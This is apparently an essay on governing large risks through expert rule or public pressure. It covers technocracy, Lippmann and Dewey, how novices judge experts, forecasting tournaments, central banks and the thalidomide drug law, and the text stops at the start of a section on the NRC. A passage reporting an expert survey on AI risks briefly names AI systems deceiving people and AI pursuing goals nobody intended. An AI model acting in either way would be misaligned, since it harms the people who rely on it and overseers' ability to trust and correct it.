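# Expert rule and public pressure as ways to govern large risks, from leaded petrol to AI

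## What it means to put experts in charge of risk

When a new substance or technology is useful but may be dangerous, someone has to decide whether to allow it and on what conditions. American officials faced that choice over leaded petrol at a hearing in 1925, and governments face it now over artificial intelligence (AI). Few people understand such a product well, and some of them work for the firms that sell it. Many more people will live with its effects, most of whom have never studied it.

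People have long disagreed about which of these groups should set the policy. One side wants experts in charge. The other doubts that a country can achieve this, and points to dangers that shrank gradually under public pressure, such as lead in petrol and roads that kill wildlife. The stakes rose during the twentieth century. *The Science-Politics Power Struggle*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises Geoff Mulgan's account, in which it had become clear by the mid-1900s that science brought pollution and the danger of nuclear war as well as vaccines and cars. Governments responded with treaties, regulation and formal risk assessment. All of these need experts, but that doesn't settle how much the experts should decide.

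### Advising, deciding and ruling

Experts can advise, as when a panel of toxicologists reports what dose of a substance harms people and a minister chooses what to do about it. They can also decide, when a legislature delegates certain decisions to an agency within limits the legislature can change. For example, unelected economists at central banks set interest rates. Or they can rule, making policy in general on the ground that they know more than anyone else.

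Technocracy is government in which experts decide policy because of their technical competence. In its weak form, they decide only in fields delegated to them. Experts who only advise are not technocrats, but their advice can come to decide policy without any change in the law. *The technocratic take-over of democracy* (Esmark, 2017) recounts the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's description of this shift. Professional staff at first serve a politician who makes the choices, but later their analysis settles the answer before it reaches the politician, who keeps a "fictitious decision-making power" and signs.

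Epistocracy is a system that gives more political power to people who know more, for instance through extra votes for citizens who pass a test. These voters hold no office and need not be experts in anything. Gunn (2021), in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, a commentary on the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, points out that political theorists have often treated epistocracy and technocracy as the same thing. Friedman himself defines technocracy very broadly, as any polity that sets out to solve social and economic problems, whoever does the solving. An ordinary voter with a view on how to cut unemployment is therefore a "citizen-technocrat". Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, thinks this definition usefully challenges the habit of treating populism and technocracy as opposites, but overlooks other parts of democratic politics. The narrower meaning of technocracy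 is better for asking who should decide, because Friedman's definition applies whoever does.

Hardly anyone objects to expert advice. Critics who call expert rule unachievable mostly mean rule by experts across government as a whole. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, for example, the economist Glen Weyl (2019) attacks the view that "most of governance and policy" belongs to people trained in formal methods, with the public judging only the results. He still wants experts to design policies, provided they explain them simply enough for outsiders to criticise and rework. Democracy Journal's *Saving Democracy* argues for "more delegation of decision-making to the most competent" but would keep equal voting rights. These positions are closer than their labels suggest, and the disagreement is over how much to delegate and on what terms. Some objections to general expert rule also apply to narrow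 delegation, since an agency with a single field can still be wrong or serve the wrong people.

### Four tests of whether expert rule is achievable

"Achievable" bundles several claims together, and an arrangement can pass on one and fail on another. There are four questions to ask of any proposal:

1. Can a government identify the competent people?
2. Can it keep them independent?
3. Can their judgment settle the question?
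4. Will the public accept their decisions?

Experts are hard to identify because the people choosing them usually lack the knowledge in question. Credentials help in fields old enough to have them. A new technology may not have a settled field yet, and then the candidates disagree about what counts as competence.

The standard worry about independence is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it exists to control. Weyl describes a subtler version that can happen without bribes or job offers. Experts form a small class with its own norms and friendships, and they leave the troubles of people outside that class out of their models. His example is the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that regulators had little contact with overstretched borrowers and moved in the same circles as the financiers who took advantage of badly designed controls. He offers this as an illustration,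 without measurements, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

Expert judgment can fail to settle a question because the question is partly about values. Toxicology cannot determine, for example, how many illnesses a cheaper fuel is worth. Experts can also get the facts wrong, which is the focus of Friedman's critique of technocracy, as Gunn sets it out. To deal with a problem, experts need to know how widespread it is, what causes it, which remedy would work and what the remedy would cost. A rule works by changing what people do, so judging a remedy means predicting behaviour. But people act on their own interpretation of a rule, which depends on ideas they have picked up over a lifetime. Those ideas differ from one person to the next and from the expert's. Friedman argues that these differences have definite causes, which the expert mostly cannot see, so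 statistics cannot smooth them away as random noise. On this account, experts therefore make wrong predictions, and their policies have effects that nobody intended.

Friedman concedes that behaviour is sometimes predictable, because schools and mass media give people many of the same ideas, and he wants researchers to check case by case. His argument also seems much stronger against some policies than others. A campaign to make millions of drivers slow down at dusk requires far more prediction than an order to refineries to leave lead out of petrol, which requires predictions about a limited number of firms that inspectors can visit.

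The last test is whether people accept expert rule. Experts who are competent, independent and right can still fail if people refuse to comply or vote out the government that appointed them. Esmark interprets the rise of populist parties as this kind of reaction, and Brexit as one result of a backlash against a technocratic European Union. This is one of several proposed explanations for populism.

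### The Technocracy movement

The idea of expert rule is much older than the word "technocracy", which the Californian engineer William H. Smyth coined in 1919. Henri de Saint-Simon, a French social theorist of the early nineteenth century, wanted scientists and industrialists to direct society. In 1921 the economist Thorstein Veblen published *The Engineers and the Price System*. In it, the absentee owners of big businesses were to give up control voluntarily, and reform-minded technicians and workers were to replace them (Jańczuk, 2026, *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*).

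Howard Scott, another engineer, turned this into a movement. It caught on during the Great Depression, when many Americans had stopped believing that businessmen or politicians knew what they were doing. Technocracy Incorporated, which Scott led from 1933, proposed to abolish both politicians and prices. Each citizen would receive an equal allotment of energy certificates and exchange them for goods according to how much energy the goods had taken to make. Nobody could trade the certificates, and they would expire to prevent hoarding.

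The excitement lasted about seven months, from June 1932, when the *New York Times* first reported on the group, to January 1933, when Scott gave a national radio address that critics found confusing. The press and business turned on him, and so did engineers. The American Engineering Council accused the technocrats of questionable data and unwarranted conclusions. Jańczuk attributes the movement's failure to its insignia, salute and military manner, which looked too much like fascism. The historian William Akin blames the lack of any workable theory of how to bring the change about. Both explanations concern getting people to accept expert rule, while the engineers' protest raises the problem of identifying the experts. That problem is at least as damaging, since a body that spoke for the profession disowned the people who proposed to rule in its name.

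In 1977 the political scientist Robert Putnam described a "technocratic mentality" that had outlived the movement. According to Jańczuk, people with this mentality want technique to replace politics, distrust politicians, and rank productivity above questions of who gets what. They also believe that most political conflict comes from misinformation and that reasoning can clear it up. If that last belief is true, expert judgment can settle nearly everything, but it can't if people who agree on the facts still want different things.

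### Lippmann and Dewey

The best-known argument about the public's side comes from the same period. In *The Phantom Public*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) argued that democratic theory held voters to an unattainable ideal, the "omnicompetent" citizen with an informed opinion on every public question. In his view, people are busy earning a living and raising children, and schools cannot prepare them because the problems change faster than teachers can learn them. Nor, he argued, does combining the opinions of millions of uninformed people produce knowledge. Lippmann wrote that he could not keep up with public business either, though following it was his main interest.

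His evidence was that turnout in presidential elections fell from 80.75 per cent of eligible voters in 1896 to 52.36 per cent in 1920, while reformers were giving voters more to decide through direct primaries and referendums. This evidence is weaker than he thought. Women could vote across the whole country for the first time in 1920, so the two figures describe different electorates. Turnout is also a poor measure of whether people could judge a question put to them plainly.

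Lippmann's argument about position has lasted better. He divided people into insiders, who are placed to understand a problem and act on it, and outsiders, who can only say yes or no to what insiders have done or propose to do. In his view, the public "intervenes occasionally" by backing one set of insiders or another. This is not a case for technocracy, because Lippmann thought competence exists only in relation to a function. Experts are outsiders like everybody else when they leave their own work, which is why excellent scientists and car manufacturers so often talk nonsense about politics.

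The philosopher John Dewey replied in lectures in 1926. He took the public's confusion seriously but rejected the remedy others drew from it, rule by intellectuals. He argued that if the masses are as ignorant, jealous and unstable as the case for such rule assumes, they are even less fit to submit quietly to experts than to share in government, and they are too powerful to be forced. The experts would have to become tools of big economic interests or ally themselves with the masses, and that alliance would bring back popular government.

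Dewey's other objection was that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. The person who wears the shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to mend it. Dewey still wanted experts to find and publish the facts, but he left the public to judge what those facts meant for common concerns. He thought nobody could say how well the public might do this while secrecy and propaganda kept the facts out of reach.

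According to Gunn, Friedman argues that society produces more information than anyone can absorb, so everyone, expert or not, filters it through stereotypes built on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Friedman objects that Dewey relied on journalists and social scientists to supply the facts but never explained what would make their samples representative. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to government by those same social scientists.

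The comparison with a shoe is more useful for thinking about risk, partly because of where it fails. People can feel some dangers, as a wearer feels a shoe pinch, but they can't feel lead in the air at low doses.

### Fixes under public pressure, and three kinds of risk

The rival to expert rule combines incremental fixes with public pressure. An incremental fix is a limited change to a rule, product or structure that reduces one identified harm and can be revised. A change is public-driven if it results mainly from pressure by voters, campaigners, litigants, donors or consumers. Dewey recommended treating policies as working hypotheses, to be watched and revised, decades before the political scientist Charles Lindblom built a theory of policy on small steps.

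Whether experts or the public drive a change is a separate question from how sweeping the change is. Technocracy Incorporated liked to illustrate its method with a streetcar whose passengers insisted on riding on the dangerous outer platform. Laws and fines would not stop them, so the engineer's answer was to build cars without platforms. That is a sensible incremental fix, and it comes from experts. Public campaigns sometimes demand sweeping change, as the American campaign to prohibit alcohol did. So a success for small fixes is not necessarily a success for public pressure, and each case needs checking for both the size of the change and who drove it.

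How well either route works also depends on the risk. Some risks are visible and recurring, such as cars hitting deer on a stretch of road. Drivers see the carcasses, every collision adds to the count, and the highway department can move a fence that turns out to be in the wrong place.

Other risks are slow and dispersed. Over decades, exhaust from leaded petrol did a little harm to each of a great many people, and no victim could identify the car responsible. Somebody has to measure a harm like this before anyone can complain about it, so public pressure depends on experts, but the experts do not need to hold power.

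An irreversible risk is one whose first full occurrence leaves no chance to correct the policy, such as a war that ended civilisation. Neglected dangers often reach the political agenda through a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm. For an irreversible risk, the event that convinced everyone might be the catastrophe itself. Expert agencies have a similar problem, because they also learn from mistakes and would have no chance to learn from this one.

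In *Technocracy vs populism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer freedomandutility (2021) proposed a rule of thumb for when to favour public opinion and when to favour experts. Uncertainty favours public opinion, because a wider range of moral views protects against the errors of one group, while high stakes favour expert opinion, because experts are more likely to be right. The rule gives no answer for risks to human survival, which combine extreme uncertainty with extreme stakes. For these, freedomandutility tentatively suggested that experts persuade the public directly until the two opinions converge. A commenter, Taymon, replied that social science cannot answer so general a question, and that "technocracy" lumps together very different complaints, such as bad incentives for decision-makers and blind spots that an outsider could have pointed out. Taymon seems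 right about the second point, and one way to distinguish these complaints is to ask about independence separately from judgment.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. One such model can write software, tutor a child and answer a chemist's questions, so people attribute a wide range of risks to it, from recurring fraud, which victims can see, to a loss of human control that might be irreversible.

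## How non-experts can tell who is competent

A minister who appoints a toxicologist usually can't check the toxicologist's work, and neither can the voters who judge the minister. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

In a well-known paper, *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other, when the novice has no opinion on the subject worth relying on. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, third parties' assessments (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thinks this evidence sometimes justifies a choice, but each kind can mislead.

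### Arguments, credentials and interests

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot check. The outsider can still watch how experts respond to each other. If one has an answer to every objection and the other repeatedly leaves objections standing, that is some evidence that the first knows more. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-prepared witnesses can seem better informed than they are, especially where people pay well for a convincing manner, as they do in court cases. The maker of a profitable product has the same reason to pay for convincing speakers at a public hearing on it.

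Credentials are harder to fake, but they are only as reliable as the field that issues them. According to Goldman, examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the examiners consider fundamental. If the examiners are wrong about these, they certify people who share their mistakes. An outsider also has to know which credentials count. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, policy-making and democracy*, point out that people unfamiliar with a field struggle to distinguish its good journals and institutes from its poor ones. And credentials can't settle a dispute between people who all have them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some professors recommended heavier lockdowns while others called for a more liberal approach, and Sweden's expert authorities at first advised markedly softer measures than those of Denmark, Finland and Norway.

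Experts' interests are often easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the companies' researchers distorted anything, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. It is still a good reason for caution that people can use without knowing any pharmacology.

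The test fails when most of a field shares the same bias, because the novice has no unbiased expert to turn to. This could have happened with lead, because the most trusted American expert on it, Robert Kehoe, had industry funding, and it could happen with AI, because many specialists have ties to AI companies.

### Counting the experts

When experts disagree, it seems natural to go with the majority. The mathematical argument for doing so comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that a group votes on a yes-or-no question with one correct answer, that each member has the same probability *p* of being right, and that their errors are independent. For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

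$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the members are right, which gives *P*. As the group grows, *P* approaches one if *p*, each member's chance of being right, is above one half, and zero if *p* is below one half.

If eleven independent experts are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. The majority of 1,001 independent voters who are each right only 52 per cent of the time does better, at about 90 per cent. Lippmann denied that combining millions of uninformed opinions could produce knowledge. On this arithmetic he was too sweeping, since voters need only be slightly better than a coin toss. But if each voter's accuracy is four percentage points lower, at 48 per cent, the majority is right only about 10 per cent of the time.

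All of this depends on the experts judging independently, which is the assumption most likely to be false. Suppose that six of the eleven trained in the same department, or work for the same employer, and always give the same answer. Their answer is always the majority verdict, so the panel is right 60 per cent of the time, no better than a single expert.

Voters are vulnerable too if they all follow the same few news sources. Suppose these sources inform them well on half of the questions and mislead them on the rest, so that each voter is right 56 per cent of the time on the first half and 48 per cent on the second. The average is still 52 per cent. But the majority nearly always gets the well-reported questions right and usually gets the others wrong, so it is now right only about 55 per cent of the time, and adding more voters wouldn't help.

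Goldman similarly argues that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert would have repeated the first one's opinion whether or not it was true. Suppose a novice is undecided about a claim, and a chemist who is right 60 per cent of the time endorses it. The chemist is 1.5 times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false (0.6 divided by 0.4), so the novice's confidence should rise from 50 to 60 per cent. If an equally good and independent colleague agrees, the ratio becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and confidence should rise to 69 per cent. If the colleague would have repeated the chemist's opinion either way, confidence should stay at 60 per cent.

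The colleague doesn't have to be fully independent of the chemist, though. In Goldman's account, the novice only needs a reason to think that the colleague is more likely to agree with the chemist when the chemist is right than when the chemist is wrong. The colleague might have run a separate experiment, or might have listened to the chemist's reasons and tried to refute them. Two scientists who argue with each other can therefore give the novice better evidence than one, even if they work together.

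In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general, and finds Goldman's examples unconvincing. He has a point, because a follower who chose carefully whom to follow has already exercised some judgment. But an outsider will rarely know how the followers chose.

A close vote is also weak evidence, even when the experts are independent. If the eleven experts split six to five, five on each side cancel out, and the novice should be only 60 per cent confident in the majority. The figure of 75 per cent is an average that includes lopsided votes. Goldman notes that fairly even splits are far more common than near-unanimity, and in those cases the reliability and independence of the people on each side matter more than their number.

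### Track records and the conditions for skill

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that novices can check an expert's past answers without having known the right ones themselves, because some questions that only experts can answer today can be answered by anyone later. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. In the same way, the person wearing Dewey's shoe can't mend it but can tell whether it still pinches after the repair. Once some experts have proved themselves like this, outsiders have a reason to trust the people those experts train or vouch for.

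An expert's track record has to be long enough to rule out luck. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about eleven of them would get at least nine right and appear skilled. Experts on a new technology may not have a track record to check.

In that case an outsider can at least ask whether people in the field become skilled. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied professionals who judge well, such as fire commanders. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements for skill. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict outcomes reliably, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

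Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both requirements, because infections have early signs and a nurse soon finds out whether she was right. Klein's colleagues studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers don't meet the regularity requirement, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

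Quick feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a talent for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them.

Most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. So someone appointing an expert needs to ask about competence at the particular task, which a distinguished career may not show. Confidence doesn't show it either, because it depends more on whether a person's information is consistent than on its quality.

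These conditions apply to intuitive judgment. A chemist who measures lead in blood follows a procedure that other laboratories can repeat, so people can trust the result without relying on the chemist's intuition. Where there are many similar past cases, a statistical formula may also work. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better than human judges in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. A new risk has few past cases to build a formula from and often no settled procedure, so governments have to rely on judgment where it is hardest to check.

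### Tetlock's political forecasters

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock ran one of the most thorough tests of expert judgment and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, participants rated the likelihood of each of three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The project took almost 20 years because Tetlock had to wait for the events to play out.

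The sample was 284 people who commented on politics and economics professionally, including academics, officials and journalists. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* puts the number of predictions at 28,000, while a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, gives 82,361. The larger number probably comes from counting each of the three outcomes separately.

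Kahneman, quoted in The New Atlantis, writes that the experts' forecasts were worse than if they had given every outcome an equal chance, and that even in the region they knew best they were not significantly better than non-specialists. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, thinks the usual summary leaves out that other people did worse than the experts and that simple algorithms did better. Both accounts could be right, since people who follow the news closely know more about politics than most.

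Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many, a distinction he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the foxes had modest but real insight, while the hedgehogs greatly overrated themselves. The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes a review by the critic Louis Menand, who says that accuracy fell as self-confidence and renown rose. If so, a minister who appoints the most famous and self-assured candidate may do worse than one who picks at random.

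Kahneman and Klein blame the environment for the experts' poor forecasts, because large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl. The results therefore don't justify handing the forecasts to the public. Tetlock's study does give some indirect support to Friedman's doubts about whether experts can foresee how people will respond to a policy. It is indirect because Tetlock scored predictions of events rather than predictions of what policies would do, which are harder to check because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy.

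Later tournaments showed that some people can forecast well over shorter periods, and that organisers can identify them. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran one from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, generally about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. IARPA used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, giving 70 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.5.

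The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock credited the win to choosing the right people, letting them interact, training them, and using an "extremizing algorithm", which moves the group's combined forecast further from 50 per cent. The reasoning is that if people with different information all lean the same way, their pooled information justifies more confidence than any one of them has. If they had instead all read the same bad report, the algorithm would exaggerate their error.

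Officials can use the tournament's scores to choose forecasters without understanding their methods. But the organisers picked questions that would resolve within about a year and had sensible forecasts between 10 and 90 per cent. Doing well on these questions is weak evidence that someone can estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe, or of anything decades away.

### Forecasts about AI

Progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, is one of the easier things to check about AI because results come in within months. Even so, in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Taking the median of a panel removes the influence of a few extreme forecasts, but not an error that most of the panel shares. Benchmark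 results reveal this error and show which forecasters came closest. They don't show that the same experts underestimate the danger from AI, which depends on much more than test scores.

Forecasts of that danger are much harder to score. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Participants rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable.

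Assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average, 21.5 per cent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping to develop weapons. When the panel assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, that average fell to 12 per cent, but no risk fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these numbers as if the risks were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated. Treating 18 risks of 10 per cent as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 85 per cent.

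The panel agreed most about who is exposed and who should act. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus only if more than 60 per cent of answers matched the median and at least 90 per cent fell within one point of it on a five-point scale. By that standard, the experts agreed for most risks that developers of general-purpose AI bear high responsibility and that users and the affected public are highly vulnerable. Consensus was much rarer in the middle of the scale, covering only 14 per cent of the "moderately vulnerable" ratings compared with 81 per cent of the "extremely vulnerable" ones.

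The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is, particularly for unprecedented risks, such as AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. They also had different priorities. When each named three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists.

A smaller Delphi study offers a partial check on the larger panel's ratings. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues questioned 29 European specialists in AI policy in 2024. Asked about threats to democratic societies, the specialists worried most about concentration of power and disinformation, and the larger panel rated closely related risks among its five most severe. However, several specialists said they were more concerned about near- and medium-term harms than about threats to human existence. The overlap is only mild confirmation,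 because specialists on both panels may well have read the same literature.

Goldman's tests give mixed results for the 272 panel members. They have relevant experience or publications, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the members are not forecasters with a record of accuracy. Only 20 per cent of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, and others volunteered, so the panel may be more worried than the field as a whole. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are easier to meet for cybercrime, which is common, than for an unprecedented catastrophe.

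The panel's members also saw one another's ratings between rounds, so their answers are not 272 independent judgments. Goldman would still count their agreement as evidence if they had tested one another's reasons, and anonymity makes that easier by hiding who is eminent. But conformity can also produce agreement. The averages are therefore more useful for deciding which risks to investigate first than as measured probabilities. The forecasts run to 2030, so governments will have to decide how far to trust the panel well before anyone can check its accuracy.

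## What happened where experts were given power

Governments have given experts power without first finding a reliable way to choose them. Central bankers, drug reviewers and nuclear regulators have held power for decades, and economists have occasionally led governments. Their results are a better guide to whether expert rule is achievable than arguments about it, though their powers varied widely.

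### Why politicians delegate, and how insulation works

Some decisions are too complex for politicians to make well. A legislature can require medicines to be safe, but its members can't assess the trial data on every new pill. Gornitzka and Holst (2015), in *The Expert-Executive Nexus in the EU*, set out the usual argument that specialised agencies can carry out policies more efficiently than politicians can. They also cite research showing that European agencies hire specialists in their own fields, such as veterinary scientists, while the staff of the European Commission are more often generalists.

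Delegation can also make a promise believable. A government that has promised low inflation may want to cut interest rates before an election, and investors and trade unions know it. They have more reason to trust the promise if someone who isn't standing for election sets the rates.

A less admirable reason for giving experts power is to avoid blame. Members of the US Congress could agree that the country had too many military bases while each fought for the one at home. Between 1988 and 2005, independent commissions drew up five lists of bases to close, and Congress could reject each list only as a whole. Members could then denounce the loss of a local base without being able to prevent it. The arrangement worked, but it had little to do with technical knowledge. Politicians who want to avoid blame may also hand experts questions about values that no expertise can answer.

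Experts who depend on politicians for their jobs can't keep a politician's promise for long, so legislatures insulate them from political pressure. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause", according to the law firm note *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (Mayer Brown, 2026). Lawyers usually take "cause" to mean misconduct or neglect rather than a disagreement over policy. If every governor served a full term, one seat would open every two years, and a president would fill only two of the seven in four years. The Federal Reserve also pays its costs from its earnings, so Congress can't cut its budget to punish it for raising interest rates.

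Two further safeguards protect the public from the experts. American agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. Courts can then strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers or its reasons are inadequate. Both safeguards make it harder for an agency to quietly favour a politician or a company, but they also slow it down.

### Central banks

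Economists have a precise account of why a government might tie its own hands over inflation. In a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, a government gains when inflation, π, turns out higher than people expected, π<sup>e</sup>, because surprise inflation briefly raises employment. It also dislikes inflation for its own sake. Its payoff is

$$U = b(\pi - \pi^e) - \frac{a}{2}\pi^2$$

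where *b* is the value it puts on the surprise and *a* is its dislike of inflation. Once people have agreed wages on the basis of what they expect, the government does best by choosing π = *b/a*. But people can work this out, so they expect *b/a* from the start. The country ends up with that much inflation and no extra employment. A promise of zero inflation wouldn't help, because if people believed it the government would gain by breaking it.

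Kenneth Rogoff's remedy, proposed in 1985, was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the government would choose 8 per cent inflation, a banker who dislikes inflation four times as much would choose 2 per cent. In Rogoff's fuller version, however, such a banker also does less to cushion the economy against shocks.

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers scored the central banks of 16 rich countries from 1 to 4 for independence and compared the scores with average inflation between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which both scored 4, averaged about 3 per cent. Spain, which scored 1.5, averaged 8.5 per cent, and New Zealand, which scored 1, averaged 7.6 per cent. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to require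 slower growth or higher unemployment.

A correlation across sixteen countries can't show that independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the same year that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation, and that countries where they are powerful get both an independent central bank and low inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 may also have wanted both. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little about inflation once they took account of other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries and found that legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. Frequent changes of governor were a better predictor of high inflation there, which suggests that a law protecting the governor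 matters less than whether politicians obey it.

Sudden changes of policy are more informative than averages. In May 1997 the new British government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates, and the long-run inflation rate implied by bond prices fell at once. In Turkey, by contrast, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and the bank then cut rates while inflation was rising. Official annual inflation rose from about 16 per cent in March 2021 to more than 85 per cent in October 2022. A worldwide surge in energy prices contributed, but no rich country with an independent central bank had inflation close to 85 per cent.

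Independent central banks still made a serious mistake in 2021, when many central bankers expected inflation to fade by itself. It peaked the next year at 9.1 per cent in the United States and 11.1 per cent in Britain. Independence keeps decisions away from politicians who want to be re-elected, but it does not prevent forecasting errors that most economists share.

Even so, central banking is probably the best evidence that delegation can work, though it is an unusually favourable case. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so outsiders can see how the bank is doing, whereas a regulator of rare accidents has no comparable monthly figure. In Britain the elected government also sets the inflation target and the bank decides only how to reach it, which leaves a large part of the value judgment with politicians.

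### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had started work there the month before. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the safety data were poor and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly while the company complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

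In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken tablets that the company gave to more than 1,000 doctors under the loose rules for drug trials.

Public pressure played no part in Kelsey's decision, since hardly anyone outside the agency and the company knew of the application. She had the training to see that the evidence was weak and the legal power to refuse approval. A toxicologist who could only advise might have raised concerns without being able to block the application.

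The new law came about differently. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, and by June 1962 his colleagues had greatly weakened his bill. On 15 July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Photographs of the children followed, and in October President Kennedy signed a stronger bill, which both houses had passed unanimously. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, through adequate and well-controlled studies, and could no longer start selling it just because a review deadline had passed. The law left out Kefauver's plan to make companies license their patents to competitors.

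Public outrage therefore got the law passed, but people who had worked on the subject for years wrote it. The law only loosely matched the problem that had caused the outrage. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a rule requiring proof that drugs work would not by itself have kept it off the market.

The law also had a drawback. Sam Peltzman (1973) calculated that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, and argued that the law harmed patients more than it helped them. His critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the missing drugs were no loss. When the FDA had outside scientists review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Neither side could count the people who died waiting for a drug that was still under review. Officials have a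 reason to be too cautious, because newspapers can show the victims of a harmful drug but usually not those of a delayed one.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in January 1975, after Congress broke up an older agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Five commissioners run it for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Fees from the companies it regulates pay for most of its budget.

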